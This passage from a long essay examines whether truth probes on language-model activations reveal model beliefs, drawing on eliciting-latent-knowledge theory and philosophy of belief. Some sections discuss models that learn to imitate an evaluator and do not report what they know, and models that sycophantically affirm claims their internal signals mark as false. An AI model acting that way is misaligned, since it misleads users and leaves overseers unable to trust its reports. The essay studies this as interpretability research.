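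Adding an instruction can also change the direction that separates true from false statements. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the direction for city facts was almost at right angles to the one found without the question. With such instructions, though, a probe trained on one-step arithmetic separated true from false city statements perfectly. Asking for a judgment seems to make the model's activations for different kinds of truth more alike. But a probe fitted to bare sentences may use the wrong direction when applied to a model answering questions.

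*On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) warned that probes trained on one or a few datasets may pick up accidental features of those datasets, and found that training on more than 40 improved generalization. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) suggests that results have been mixed because activations contain truth directions of varying generality, from some that work across most domains to some that work in only one. Probes trained on one domain often failed in another, but a probe trained on all the domains did well in each. The similarity between two probes' directions, adjusted for how the activations spread out, almost perfectly predicted how well one would work in the other's domain (R² = 0.98).

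Two of their findings make it harder to treat the most general direction as the model's belief. Directions specific to one domain changed the models' output more than general ones did. Also, the training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant moved sycophantic lying, in which a model falsely agrees with a user, further from the other kinds of truth and falsehood. A probe trained on plain facts may therefore be unreliable when a chat model agrees with a user under pressure, and researchers should test it on such cases before relying on it.

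A probe's signal can weaken when a statement is worded unusually. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* tested this by rewriting true and false statements with typos, unusual word order, negations and French or Spanish translations. It trained new probes on the altered text, so a low score couldn't be due to an old probe failing to transfer. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probes' AUC was at least 0.96 on the original simple statements and fell steadily as the model assigned the wording lower probability. The AUC computed from the model's own true/false answers fell faster. The decline also appeared on exam questions that the model had answered correctly in their usual form. When the probe and the answer disagree on a strangely worded question, the most likely explanation may be that both are unreliable there.

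### What is true and what a judge would accept

People supply the labels for a truth probe, so the probe could learn to detect what those people would judge to be true. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described this problem for AI systems that learn to answer questions, in a report on "eliciting latent knowledge". They wanted a training method that would make a system report what it knows, including facts its developers can't check. If the developers reward answers they judge to be correct, the system can earn the reward by reporting what it knows or by acting as a "human simulator", which works out what a person would conclude and gives that answer.

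Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, use the example of a system that learns to judge whether computer code is correct. An engineer labels every training example correctly. The labels fit "predict whether the code is correct" and "predict what the engineer would say" equally well, and the two rules give different answers only on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice.

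The same can happen with a probe. Suppose engineers label 1,000 simple programs as correct or incorrect, without a mistake. A probe that detects correctness and a probe that detects the engineers' verdict both score 100%. The engineers then label 100 harder programs and wrongly approve 30 of them. By these labels, the probe for the engineers' verdict still scores 100%, and the probe for correctness scores 70%. More test data from the same engineers would make the wrong probe look better. That probe would also conflict with every honest answer the model gave about those 30 programs.

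Friedl and colleagues prove that a broad class of training methods can't guarantee an honest system, meaning one that reports whatever it considers most probable.

1. An evaluator rewards an answer if it matches the evaluator's own best guess.
2. In training, the evaluator's best guess is always right. Answering truthfully and answering as the evaluator would therefore earn the same reward in every training situation.
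3. Somewhere outside training, the evaluator makes a mistake, and the two policies give different answers.
4. If the training method has no preference among systems that perform optimally in training, it may produce either one.

The theorem shows that the method may produce a system that imitates the evaluator, but not how likely this is. A companion theorem shows that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict, every system that performs optimally imitates the evaluator.

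Both theorems are about training a system through its answers, so their assumptions fit truth probes only in part.

| Assumption | Does it hold for a truth probe? |
|---|---|
| Training depends only on the system's behavior | No. A probe reads the activations. |
| Training has no preference among equally successful results | Doubtful. A linear probe can find only what lies along a line in the activations, and each fitting method favors some lines over others. |
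| The evaluator is right in training and wrong somewhere else | Roughly, if the labels cover only simple facts. |
| The trained system performs optimally in training | Only approximately, since most probes make some errors. |
| The system and its developers divide the world into the same variables, and each question refers clearly to one of them | Unknown. A model may not sort vague or unusual claims into true and false as people do. |

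The impossibility result therefore doesn't show that truth probes must fail, but a weaker conclusion does apply to them. If the activations contain one signal for truth and another for what people would judge true, and the two agree on every training statement, then the labels don't determine which one the probe learns. That depends on which signal is easier to detect. Language models learn by predicting text that people wrote, so we can't assume they lack the second signal.

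If the labels contain systematic mistakes, and the activations carry the information needed to reproduce them, the probe that best fits the labels will reproduce those mistakes. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that the scientific facts in their tests included the claim that humans have five senses, which is a textbook simplification. With enough labels like this, a probe for what textbooks state would fit the labels better than a probe for truth.

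Friedl and colleagues suggest that developers could examine a system's internals to provide feedback during training. The theorem's assumption that training depends only on behavior would then no longer hold. But this would help only if the internal signal tracked what the system takes to be true rather than what the evaluator would think, so developers would face the original problem again when choosing the signal.

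### Tests for what a probe tracks

Researchers can rule out many of the rival explanations one at a time, but no single test in this table rules out all of them.

| Test | Rival it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Negate the statements | Sentence form | Common belief, likelihood and human judgment, which usually reverse along with truth |
| Compare near-identical true and false statements | Topic and length | Likelihood and common belief, which differ within each pair |
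| Train on some topics and test on others | Features of one topic | Anything that goes with truth on every topic |
| Train a classifier on the words alone | Wording | Anything the model works out from the words |
| Compare the probe with a direction for likely text | Plausibility | Other rivals, and cases in which the two directions overlap |
| Include instructions to answer falsely | The answer that the instructions call for | Whether the signal survives in ordinary conversation |
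| Include characters with mistaken opinions | A character's view | The view of a typical reader |
| Use true statements that most people reject | Common belief | The judgment of the better-informed people who wrote the labels |
| Check the labels later against better evidence | The first labelers' judgment | The judgment of whoever checked |
| Alter the signal and observe the output | Signals that the model doesn't use | What the signal is about |

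*Social Priors* (2026) used negation to test a truth probe. It fitted the general truth direction of Bürger and colleagues once, on Qwen3-32B, and applied it to 15 models, with AUCs between 0.94 and 1.00 on new statements. Each fine-tuned version treated one of four descriptions of the world as true and the other three as false. Negating a claim should lower the probe's score if the model accepts the claim and raise it if the model rejects it, and this happened in all 12 testable cases. This rules out a probe that merely reacts to the word "not", but a probe that detects what the training text asserted would also pass. Despite the high AUCs, the typical probe recognized only half of the true statements when the cut-off let through 1% of the false ones.

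Comparing near-identical statements can greatly reduce the need for labels. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) took the difference between the activations for the true and false statements in each pair and looked for the main direction of these differences in 14 models. Outside information is then needed only to decide which end of the direction means "true". But in a pair such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Spain", the true sentence is also the more familiar one.

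Instructions can cause a similar problem. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that if researchers train a probe only on text in which the model gives the answer its instructions call for, the probe can't distinguish the truth from the prescribed answer. A different probe may still read the truth easily from the activations, so the first probe's failure doesn't show that the model has lost the information.

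A statement can also be true from one point of view and false from another. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) warned that a probe might detect how common a belief is or what a person mentioned in the text would think, and found that adding a premise before a statement could change the probe's verdict on it. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) tested one such alternative using statements that people believed in some past era. The direction that separated these from statements people of that era would have rejected was almost at right angles to the truth direction, so in that experiment the truth probe wasn't simply detecting what a character from the period would accept. The paper still cautions that the probe may track coherence or likelihood.

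In one study, a probe trained on plain text still separated true from false statements when used in a chat, but the scores shifted as a group. The researchers therefore compared groups of statements instead of relying on absolute scores. A researcher who kept the cut-off from plain text could find conflicts between the probe and the model's answers that came entirely from the change of format.

Popular misconceptions are the best test of whether a probe detects common belief instead of truth. Reading activations worked well on the misconception questions in *The Confidence Manifold*, where a probe that detected only common belief should have done badly. But a probe trained on such questions might still learn what a debunked myth sounds like. The pressured-agreement case offers a similar test, because many people think that Sydney is the capital of Australia. An internal signal that marks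 this claim as false is unlikely to track common belief, whereas the probe's "no" about Sting could reflect it. Neither result rules out a signal that tracks what reference books state.

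## Representationalism: belief as an inner state with a certain role

Even a probe that detected truth and nothing else would show what a language model believes only if believing something consists in having the kind of inner state the probe detects. Representationalists hold something close to this view. They think that someone who believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia has a mental representation with that content, meaning an inner state that is true if Canberra is the capital and false if it isn't. The representation must also play the role of a belief, and most of the dispute about probes concerns this requirement.

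### One content, many roles

A person can believe, hope or imagine that it will rain. These states have the same content, so something else must make one of them a belief. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, developing an image from Stephen Schiffer, pictured the mind as having boxes. A representation of rain in the belief box makes its owner take an umbrella, while the same representation in the desire box might lead a farmer to check the forecast.

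The boxes in the "belief box" image stand for relations. To believe that it will rain is to be related to a representation of rain in the way that counts as believing, wherever the mind keeps that representation. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, think the image tempts people to look for one place where the mind keeps its beliefs.

A language model's activations could likewise mark "Sting is a police officer" as true, as something the user thinks, as a supposition, or as the next thing a character will say. A probe that separates true from false statements doesn't by itself show which of these marks it detects, or how the model uses that mark.

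Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum hold a view called psychofunctionalism, which leaves it to cognitive science instead of common sense to determine what makes a relation the belief relation. On this view, beliefs are the states that obey the laws psychologists discover about how people acquire, store and change beliefs. One example comes from a 1959 experiment by Festinger and Carlsmith, in which participants did a boring task and then received either $1 or $20 for telling other people that it was fun. Those who got $1 later said they liked the task more. According to Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, $20 was a good enough reason to lie, but people who had lied for $1 could keep thinking well of themselves only by coming to believe that the task had been fun.

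It is unclear what this version of the view requires of a language model. Its laws describe people, who adjust their beliefs to protect their self-esteem, and nobody expects a model to do that. If every human law counts, models probably have no beliefs, however well their internal signals track truth and guide their answers. If only some count, someone has to choose them, and cognitive scientists have not yet studied language models long enough to do so.

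Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum use a classic card-sorting experiment to argue for inner representations. People sorted playing cards faster and with fewer mistakes when told to collect spades and clubs than when told to collect cards that were neither diamonds nor hearts, although both instructions pick out the same cards. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain this by saying that the instructions produce representations with different structures, one of which contains two negations. They argue that a theory of belief as a set of behavioral tendencies can describe the difference in performance but not explain it.

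### The argument that the probe wins

Representationalism seems to favor the probe whenever it conflicts with the model's answer. The argument has three premises.

1. A belief is an inner representation.
2. The probe reads that representation.
3. The model's answer is only an effect of it.

If all three are true, when the probe and the answer disagree, the probe shows what the model believes, and the answer shows only what later processing did with that belief.

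The third premise is appealing because of how people behave. What someone says depends on what she believes and also on what she wants, fears or has promised. One way economists get around this is to pay a person 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if a claim turns out to be true and 1 − x² dollars if it turns out to be false, where x is the confidence she announces. If she is 70% sure, she earns 79 cents on average by announcing 0.7 and only 70 cents by announcing 1, so she does best by reporting her actual confidence. Levinstein and Herrmann, who tested early truth probes on negated sentences, point out that this doesn't work on a language model, which can't receive the money and may not care about it. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), they therefore recommend looking inside the model. We have less behavior to go on than with people, but we can see and change every activation.

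Researchers usually support the second premise by citing the accuracy of probes. Keller and Eisenmann infer from the probes of Bürger and colleagues that a model already determines in its early to middle layers whether a statement is true. They compare probing to the neuroscience technique of training classifiers on brain scans to find out what information the brain represents. Probes have much finer data than brain scans, in which one unit typically averages the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons. But even with finer data, finding information doesn't show what the system does with it. For example, *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) found that how accurately probes recover sentence structure from language models' activations did not convincingly predict how well the models do on grammar tests.

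The argument also uses "representation" in two senses. The first premise is plausible only if the word means a representation that plays the role of a belief, since hopes and suppositions involve representations too. The probe's accuracy supports the second premise only if the word means any state that carries the information. The argument therefore needs another premise, that the state the probe reads plays the role of a belief, and this is usually what is in dispute.

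### The answer comes from an inner state too

The third premise is true, but it supports the probe less than it seems to. Inner representations cause the answer, but the premise doesn't show that the probe has found the ones that caused it.

A little algebra makes this clearer. A model gives each word a score by multiplying its final-layer activations h by that word's weights and adding up the results. The score for "yes" minus the score for "no" is therefore also a weighted sum, d·h, where d is the difference between the two words' weights. When the model turns scores into probabilities, the share that goes to "yes" rather than "no" is

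sigmoid(d·h)

This has the same form as a truth probe, sigmoid(w·h + b). If the probe reads the final layer, the conflict is between readings of the same vector along two different directions.

In the toy example, the activations for the Sting claim are h = (0.5, −1.5, 1.0). A probe with weights w = (1.2, 0.8, −0.6) and constant b = 0.1 gives the claim a probability of 0.25. If the direction the model uses to choose its answer is d = (1.0, −0.6, 0.8), then d·h = 0.5 + 0.9 + 0.8 = 2.2, and "yes" gets a share of 0.90. The model certainly uses d, because that is how it chooses the word, but whether it also uses w is an open question.

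We can answer it for the toy model by adding w to the activations, which gives (1.7, −0.7, 0.4). The probe's output rises from 0.25 to 0.79, so it now classifies the claim as true. The share for "yes" rises only from 0.90 to 0.92, because the arrows barely overlap. In a real model, a signal in an earlier layer passes through many further computations, and only an experiment can show how it affects the answer. But Liu and colleagues fitted their probes to the final layer, so the original Sting conflict has roughly the same form as the toy one.

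This doesn't show that the model believes its answer. The arrow d carries information about which word comes next, which a model must also represent when it is playing a part or telling a user what they want to hear. That makes d more like an intention to speak than a belief. A representationalist has to look for a state that marks the claim as true or false and helps produce the answer when the model has no reason to say anything else.

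### Four conditions for a belief-like signal

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for an internal signal to count as belief-like. Accuracy requires the signal to be mostly right on questions where we would expect the model to have true beliefs. Coherence requires it to respect logic and meaning, so that it treats a claim and its negation as opposites and paraphrases as equivalent. Uniformity requires that the same way of reading the signal work across subjects. Use requires that the model tend to rely on the signal, in a way appropriate to belief, when it computes its output.

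Signals can meet each condition to different degrees. If nothing inside a model meets them well enough, Herrmann and Levinstein think that describing the model as having beliefs would not be very useful. In that case, neither the probe nor the answer would tell us what the model believes.

The accuracy condition could prejudge conflicts if researchers applied it to every question. Suppose a model believes a popular myth, so the state that works as its belief marks the myth as true. A researcher who picks the most accurate signal will choose any other state that marks the myth as false, and will then report that the model knows better than it says. Herrmann and Levinstein limit the condition to settled questions, much as someone interpreting an unknown language starts with whether it is raining and leaves monetary policy for later. They would look for false beliefs only after a method had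 been shown to work on true ones. A probe trained on common misconceptions, with the correct answers as labels, lacks this safeguard.

Their fourth condition matters most, because a signal that merely carries information can meet the first three. An example shows how demanding it is. Suppose a model has to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple to someone going out in the rain, and researchers move its activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward falsity. If the model now recommends the newspaper, the signal has affected a decision about what to carry, as well as any judgment about whether the sentence is true. Similarly, if they reverse the signal for "75 is bigger than 50", the model might recommend a $75 record player over a $50 one because it is "cheaper".

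These examples are hypothetical, and most experiments haven't met the standard they set. Marks and Tegmark showed that adding a truth direction pushes a model from "FALSE" toward "TRUE" when it labels statements. That is good evidence that the model uses the direction for labeling. But if the direction affected only the choice between those two words, it would hardly count as a belief about Chicago.

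Whether a model uses a representation is harder to test for beliefs than for simpler representations. If researchers change a model's representation of "people" from plural to singular, the next word should change from "are" to "is". The effect of changing a belief depends on what else is going on in the system, since true beliefs help an honest speaker to inform and a dishonest one to deceive.

A conflict is evidence, but not proof, that the signal didn't guide the answer. An honest answer guided by the signal would have agreed with it, but a system trying to say something false would need the signal to identify the truth it has to avoid. Suppose a signal marks "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as false, the model tells a user that the claim is true, and researchers then reverse the signal. Whether the model's answer changes depends on how the conflict arose.

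| How the conflict arose | Model's reply to the same user after the reversal | Its other answers and choices about Sydney |
|---|---|---|
| The model aims to say something false | changes to "no" | change |
| Pressure from the user overrides the signal | stays "yes" | change |
| The model doesn't use the signal | stays "yes" | stay the same |

Researchers who looked only at the original reply couldn't tell the last two rows apart. The middle row would also fit a seller who wants the sale and would deny that the house has termites whatever he believed. To find out whether a signal plays the role of belief, researchers have to reverse it and see what changes well beyond the sentence that caused the conflict.

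### How much use is enough

A signal need not guide everything the model says on a topic to count as a belief. A dinner guest who politely agrees with his host's mistake about the capital of Australia still has a belief about it, even though what he knows makes no difference to what he says. If a signal had to guide every answer, then whenever a model agreed under pressure with a claim its internal signal contradicted, we would have to conclude that the signal was not a belief, without running an experiment.

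Herrmann and Levinstein require that the model "tend to use" the signal. That allows for exceptions, but a tendency depends on which situations we count. Suppose the signal decides the model's answer whenever users ask plainly, but never when they press the model to agree. If 80 of 100 users ask plainly, the signal decides 80% of the answers. If only 20 ask plainly, it decides 20%, though the network hasn't changed. Whether the model believes something shouldn't depend on who happens to be using it.

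A better standard is that the signal guides the output unless something overrides it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's distinction between storing a belief and accessing it supports this. In one of their cases, a person reads that a bridge will be closed, drives toward it anyway, and remembers the message only on the way. He had the belief all along but failed to retrieve it. They also say that a stored representation can be available to more or fewer mental systems, more or less easily, and with a larger or smaller effect on behavior. A state can therefore fail to guide behavior on one occasion and still be a belief.

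We could blame any failure on an unseen override, so we need independent evidence that one exists. Researchers would have to identify what blocks the signal, remove it and show that the signal then guides the answer. Pressured agreement is a promising case to test, because Pandey traced it to a small set of components. If a signal has no influence in any situation, the model isn't overriding it but simply doesn't use it.

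Some signals don't influence the output the way a belief would. Removing the features that Tiwari and colleagues identified mostly flipped answers from "True" to "False", whatever the facts were, and pushing along Ding and Zhang's direction didn't reliably change answers. For representationalists to count a signal as a belief, it should move answers toward whatever would be sensible if the claim were true.

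### All four conditions at once

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied all four conditions to language models. They fitted controlled linear probes to the residual stream (the running vector for each token that every layer reads and adds to) and to single attention heads (units within a layer that each gather information from earlier tokens). They then steered the models by shifting activations along the probes' directions.

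Large models did well on accuracy, and steering reliably changed their later behavior. Coherence was only moderate, as measured with calibrated probes and by moving probes between datasets. Probes trained on varied data found truth directions that stayed consistent across subjects. The results were especially encouraging for single attention heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have beliefs according to some standard accounts, such as minimal functionalism, which requires only a basic version of belief's role.

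Reliable steering is better evidence that a model uses a signal than the mixed results of earlier experiments. But it only shows what happens when researchers manipulate the signal. When the signal and the model's answer disagree, we want to know whether the signal affected that answer without any intervention. A signal can change an answer when amplified even if it has no effect at its normal strength.

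A moderately coherent signal can be inconsistent on the same claims where it conflicts with the model's answers. Suppose a signal contradicts itself on 15 of 100 claims, for example by marking both a claim and its negation as true, and contradicts the model's answers on 10. All ten conflicts could fall among those fifteen claims. Before treating a conflict as a sign of hidden belief, researchers should check the signal on the claim's negation and a few paraphrases.

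A probe trained on varied data can similarly appear consistent across subjects by adding up separate signals. Suppose true and false statements about cities have the activations (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and true and false statements about animals have (0, 1) and (0, −1). The two subjects share no signal, yet a probe with weights (1, 1) scores every true statement as 1 and every false one as −1. Ying and colleagues found both broad and narrow truth directions in real models, and the narrow ones had more effect on the output. In that case the signal that best meets the uniformity condition isn't the one that best meets the use condition, and Herrmann and Levinstein's list doesn't settle which to prefer. But they regard uniformity as partly a practical matter, since a signal that changed form with every topic would be hard for researchers to find, so use seems more important.

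### Belief, acceptance and context

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, object that a signal could do well on all four conditions without being a belief. It might be what the philosopher Michael Bratman calls acceptance, treating a claim as settled for the purpose at hand. A pilot who thinks her fuel gauge is probably fine may still plan her flight as if it were broken, because running out of fuel would be fatal. She accepts that the gauge is broken without believing it. Her acceptance guides her actions and fits with her other plans, and she could accept claims about any subject.

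Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same from one context to another, whereas acceptance depends on what is at stake. The pilot would trust the gauge on a short flight with full tanks, though she has learned nothing new about it. To tell acceptance from belief, we have to vary the stakes and the evidence separately. Friedman and Duede think probes are much too coarse for this, and that just designing a suitable dataset would be a research project in itself.

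Beliefs that are split by context raise a similar problem. The philosopher David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that a nearby railroad ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He could hold all three beliefs because he didn't consider them together. If a language model's beliefs are divided like this, a probe trained in one context may find a belief that is inactive in another.

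A probe can also reflect its designers' concepts. Friedman and Duede mention a network trained on the board game Othello, where researchers got very different results depending on whether their probes looked for black and white squares or for "my turn" and "your turn". A probe for "true" may likewise miss the distinction the model uses.

Friedman and Duede would therefore begin with behavior. They follow critics in neuroscience who hold that scientists can't understand neural circuits without first studying what animals do with them. For example, some electric fish shift their electrical signals to avoid jamming one another. Researchers had to watch the fish hunt to see that signals across the whole body were mostly communication, while signals on a small part of it came from prey. They then discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. For language models, Friedman and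 Duede treat a conversation as the environment and propose varying four parts of it: the model's training and standing instructions, the prompts, the available tools and the earlier conversation. Researchers would then observe what the model writes and which tools it uses. They could do this without deciding whether the model has beliefs. Friedman and Duede still see a place for work on internals, though not the leading one.

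A representationalist can agree that the experiments are necessary. A belief's role consists partly in its effects on behavior, so identifying a belief requires looking at behavior in varied circumstances. Representationalists can also explain split beliefs. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum do so by proposing that beliefs are held in separate stores. On their account, a person can sincerely say that all races are equal but cross the street to avoid someone of another race, because the belief that governs what he says is stored separately from a contradictory belief that governs where he walks.

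But behavior alone can leave the question open. Suppose a model tells one insistent user that the capital of Australia is Sydney and everyone else that it is Canberra. It may have changed its mind in that one conversation, or it may be playing along. If a signal that normally guides the model's answers about capitals still marks "Sydney" as false in that conversation, that is evidence that it is playing along. Further behavior might also settle the matter, for instance if the model went on to book a trip to the parliament in Canberra, but researchers could read the signal even without such evidence. The objection succeeds against probes trained and tested only on plain sentences, but it is much weaker against a study that reads the signal while varying stakes, evidence and context.

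Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, came close to such a study. They gave Llama-3 70B and Gemma-3 27B questions with a false suggestion, using only questions that the models answered correctly without it. Some prompts attributed the false answer to *Encyclopedia Britannica*, and others to an anonymous Reddit post. Other prompts told the model to trust its own knowledge over the user's, or to treat the user as an absolute authority. The source is evidence about whether the suggestion is true, whereas the instruction to defer to the user mostly concerns how the model should respond to it.

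To measure the competing answers inside the model, the researchers inserted each activation vector from its reasoning into a separate prompt, in place of the last word of "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model then wrote about Paris, that vector counted toward Paris. An answer's dominance is the share of all vectors, across tokens and layers, that count toward it. For example, 100 tokens and 50 layers give 5,000 vectors. If 900 yield "Paris" and 400 yield "New York", their dominance scores are 0.18 and 0.08, and Paris leads by 0.10.

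The manipulations changed dominance significantly, and the leading answer predicted the model's final answer. When the researchers amplified one of the answers internally, they steered the final choice 66.7% to 85.4% of the time. So these models have competing inner states that respond to the prompt and help determine the final answer.

It is less clear whether the states are beliefs or acceptances. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues define a belief as a representation of a possible answer that emerges as the model processes its input. They deliberately avoid requiring the model to represent the answer as true, so an acceptance would fit the definition equally well. Their prompts suggest a way to tell the two apart. A more reliable source should strengthen a belief, but an order to defer to the user should not, because it gives no evidence about the capital of France. If the order alone raised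 the dominance of "New York", that would suggest that the measure tracks acceptance. Applying the same manipulations to a truth probe would show whether its signal was steadier.

### What the model believes in the three cases

In the Sting case, a representationalist should withhold judgment, because until we intervene on the probe's signal, we don't know whether it plays the role of a belief. If the probe gives "no" only 55%, the model might have no settled belief, although a probe's confidence needn't match the model's. If the probe gives "no" 97%, the next step is to reverse the signal and ask related questions, such as whether Sting wears a uniform or can arrest people. If those answers change sensibly, the model believes that Sting is not a police officer, and something else produced the "yes", perhaps the link between his name and his band's name.

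The experiment might also show that the model has two contradictory beliefs. One inner state could mark the claim as false and guide answers about Sting's career, while another guided the answer when the model is asked only whether he is a police officer. On Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account, people have contradictory beliefs of this sort. The probe and the answer would then each reveal one of the model's beliefs.

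The pressured-agreement case suits the view best. The model names Canberra as the capital when asked plainly, so it has the information and can act on it. If the signal that guides this plain answer still marks "Sydney" as false when the user insists, the model believes that the capital is Canberra and says otherwise under pressure. Both parts of this condition need testing, that the signal guides the plain answer and that it still marks "Sydney" as false under pressure. In *Not One Belief*, the probe's output followed whichever answer the model kept after the user replied. Where that happens and the signal plays the role of a belief, the natural conclusion is that the belief itself changed with the conversation.

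For a representationalist, the model doesn't have the belief in the unused-signal case, however accurate the signal is. A doctor can reliably tell from a patient's blood that she is anemic, even if she has no idea. In that case, the information is inside her, but she lacks a state with that content that she can reason from and act on. A signal that changes nothing the model says or does is like the information in her blood.

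This verdict depends on the model not using the signal, which is hard to show. The model may hold the same information in several places, so altering one copy has no effect because the others make up for it. After Bürger and colleagues removed both of their truth directions from a model's activations, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities. Researchers would have to alter all the copies together before concluding that the information has no role.

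A signal might also affect other inner states without ever affecting the output. Suppose that reversing the signal for "Sting is a police officer" also reversed the signals for "Sting carries a badge" and "Sting has police training", but changed nothing the model said. The signal would then take part in something like inference, which Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum regard as central to belief, so they could reasonably call it a belief that the model can't access. It would still fail Herrmann and Levinstein's use condition, which concerns the model's output.

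## Dispositionalism: belief as a pattern of tendencies

A hot-tempered person gets angry over small things and cools down slowly. We can call someone hot-tempered without knowing what in her brain makes her so, because the word describes a pattern in how she reacts. Dispositionalists think "believes" works in much the same way. On their view, to believe there is beer in the fridge is to have the tendencies that go with that belief, whatever mechanism produces them. When a probe and an answer disagree, a dispositionalist wants to know what else the model would say and do.

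### The profile of a believer

Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, describes a disposition with a conditional statement:

If condition C holds, then object O will, or probably will, enter state S.

Salt is soluble because it dissolves if put in water. A belief involves many such conditionals. Schwitzgebel calls the cluster a "dispositional stereotype", or profile, and sorts the dispositions in it into three kinds. He was writing about people, but the first two kinds apply easily to a language model.

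| Kind of disposition | A person who believes there is beer in the fridge | A model that believes Canberra is the capital of Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioral | says so when asked, goes to the fridge when she wants a beer | names Canberra under different wordings, sends a user to Canberra to see the parliament |
| Cognitive | concludes that there is beer in the house | concludes that Sydney is not the capital |
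| Experiential | feels surprise if the fridge is empty | unknown, since nobody knows whether models have experiences |

To believe something is to have dispositions that match its profile closely enough in the respects that matter. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient, and which ones matter depends partly on why we are asking. Schwitzgebel gives the example of a child who has read that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620 but isn't sure who the Pilgrims were. If we want to know how she will do on a quiz about dates, we can say that she believes it. Her state of mind is the same if we want to know whether she thinks Europeans landed there, but then we would hesitate to say so.

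Dispositions hold only when other things are equal. Suppose Joe has beer in his fridge but is stingy with it, so he tells a thirsty guest that he has none. His denial doesn't count against the claim that he believes the beer is there, and neither would his silence if speaking would set off a bomb. Schwitzgebel calls circumstances like his stinginess or the bomb excusing conditions. If Joe denied having beer with no wish to lie, no misunderstanding and no outside force, we would conclude that he didn't realize it was there.

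Schwitzgebel doubts that any exact rule separates excused failures from the rest. He considers how many kinds of circumstances the failure occurs in and how much those circumstances matter. Excused failures tend to occur in a narrow range of circumstances. For example, once the thirsty guest has gone home, Joe acts like someone who knows he has beer.

### One answer shows one disposition

A dispositionalist doesn't have to take the model's answer as its belief, even though the answer is behavior and the probe's output isn't. An answer to one question shows only one disposition. The profile for "Sting is a police officer" also includes what the model would say if someone asked for Sting's occupation without suggesting one, what it would write in a short biography of him, and whether it would put him on a list of speakers for a police conference.

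In *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*, Schwitzgebel (2022) rejects "intellectualism," the view that sincerely asserting something is enough, or nearly enough, for believing it. A parent may say that her children's happiness matters more than their grades and then live as if the reverse were true, so he distrusts questionnaires as a measure of beliefs that people have to live by. Asking a language model a set of true/false questions is giving it a questionnaire. Models that only write text have fewer ways to act on a claim than people do, but stating a fact still differs from relying on it in a plan.

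People can also recognize facts they can't recall. Schwitzgebel can confirm the last names of many college acquaintances if someone suggests them, but he can't come up with them himself. A yes/no question and an open question therefore test different dispositions, and "Is Sting a police officer?" tests only the response to a suggestion.

It also matters which dispositions don't fit the profile, not just how many. Suppose researchers give two models 40 questions and tasks about Sting, and each model responds on 30 of them as if he were a musician. The first model's ten failures all come from yes/no questions that contain the word "police". The second model fails on about a quarter of every kind of question. Both match 75% of the profile, but we can predict only the first model's failures.

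### Between believing and not believing

Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* describes Juliet, a white philosophy professor who has studied the evidence and sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent. Yet she is more surprised by an insightful comment from a black student than from a white or Asian student, and her bias affects her grading. Schwitzgebel argues that this is a case of in-between belief, in which neither "she believes it" nor "she doesn't" is quite right. "She believes it" is good enough for predicting which side she will take in a debate, but "she doesn't" is a fairer answer for a black student deciding whether to take her class. A careful description would specify the situations in which she reacts as an egalitarian and those in which she doesn't.

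In-between belief is different from low confidence. Someone who is 60% sure of a claim hesitates whenever it comes up, but Juliet doesn't hesitate when she speaks in a debate or when she reacts in class. The same difference can arise in a language model. Suppose one model gives "yes" a share of 0.5 under two wordings of a question, and another gives it 0.95 under one wording and 0.05 under the other. Both average 0.5, but the first model is undecided and the second is a candidate for in-between belief. Neither a single query score nor an average of several would show this difference.

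Other philosophers have tried to give a definite answer about people like Juliet.

| Reading | What Juliet believes | Schwitzgebel's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Her considered judgment decides | The races are equal | It ignores her everyday reactions, which matter most to the people around her |
| Her everyday reactions decide | They are not equal | It ignores how she reasons and what she endorses when she reflects |
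| Her belief shifts with the situation | Equal in a debate, unequal in class | It can't tell us what she believes while she is mowing the lawn |
| She holds both beliefs | Both | We have to add in which respects she believes each, and then the additions tell us everything |

The objection about mowing the lawn also matters for probes. A model has activations only while it processes text, so between conversations a probe has nothing to read. The model's dispositions remain, just as salt in a jar remains soluble. A representationalist can reply that the network stores its beliefs in its weights. But a probe reads activations, not weights, and the sentence that produces those activations may prompt the network to work out an answer it hadn't stored.

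Schwitzgebel introduced the example of the driver who heads for a closed bridge. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think the driver has a stored belief that the bridge is closed but fails to retrieve it. Schwitzgebel prefers to say that the driver knows the bridge is closed but only partly believes it, because knowledge is a capacity and belief is a tendency. Most epistemologists disagree because they think knowledge requires belief. If Schwitzgebel is right, researchers could show that a model knows more than it says without showing that it believes what it knows. If a model produces a fact when given the right prompt but seldom uses it otherwise, it would be natural to say that the model knows the fact without fully believing it.

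### Alief, a rival explanation

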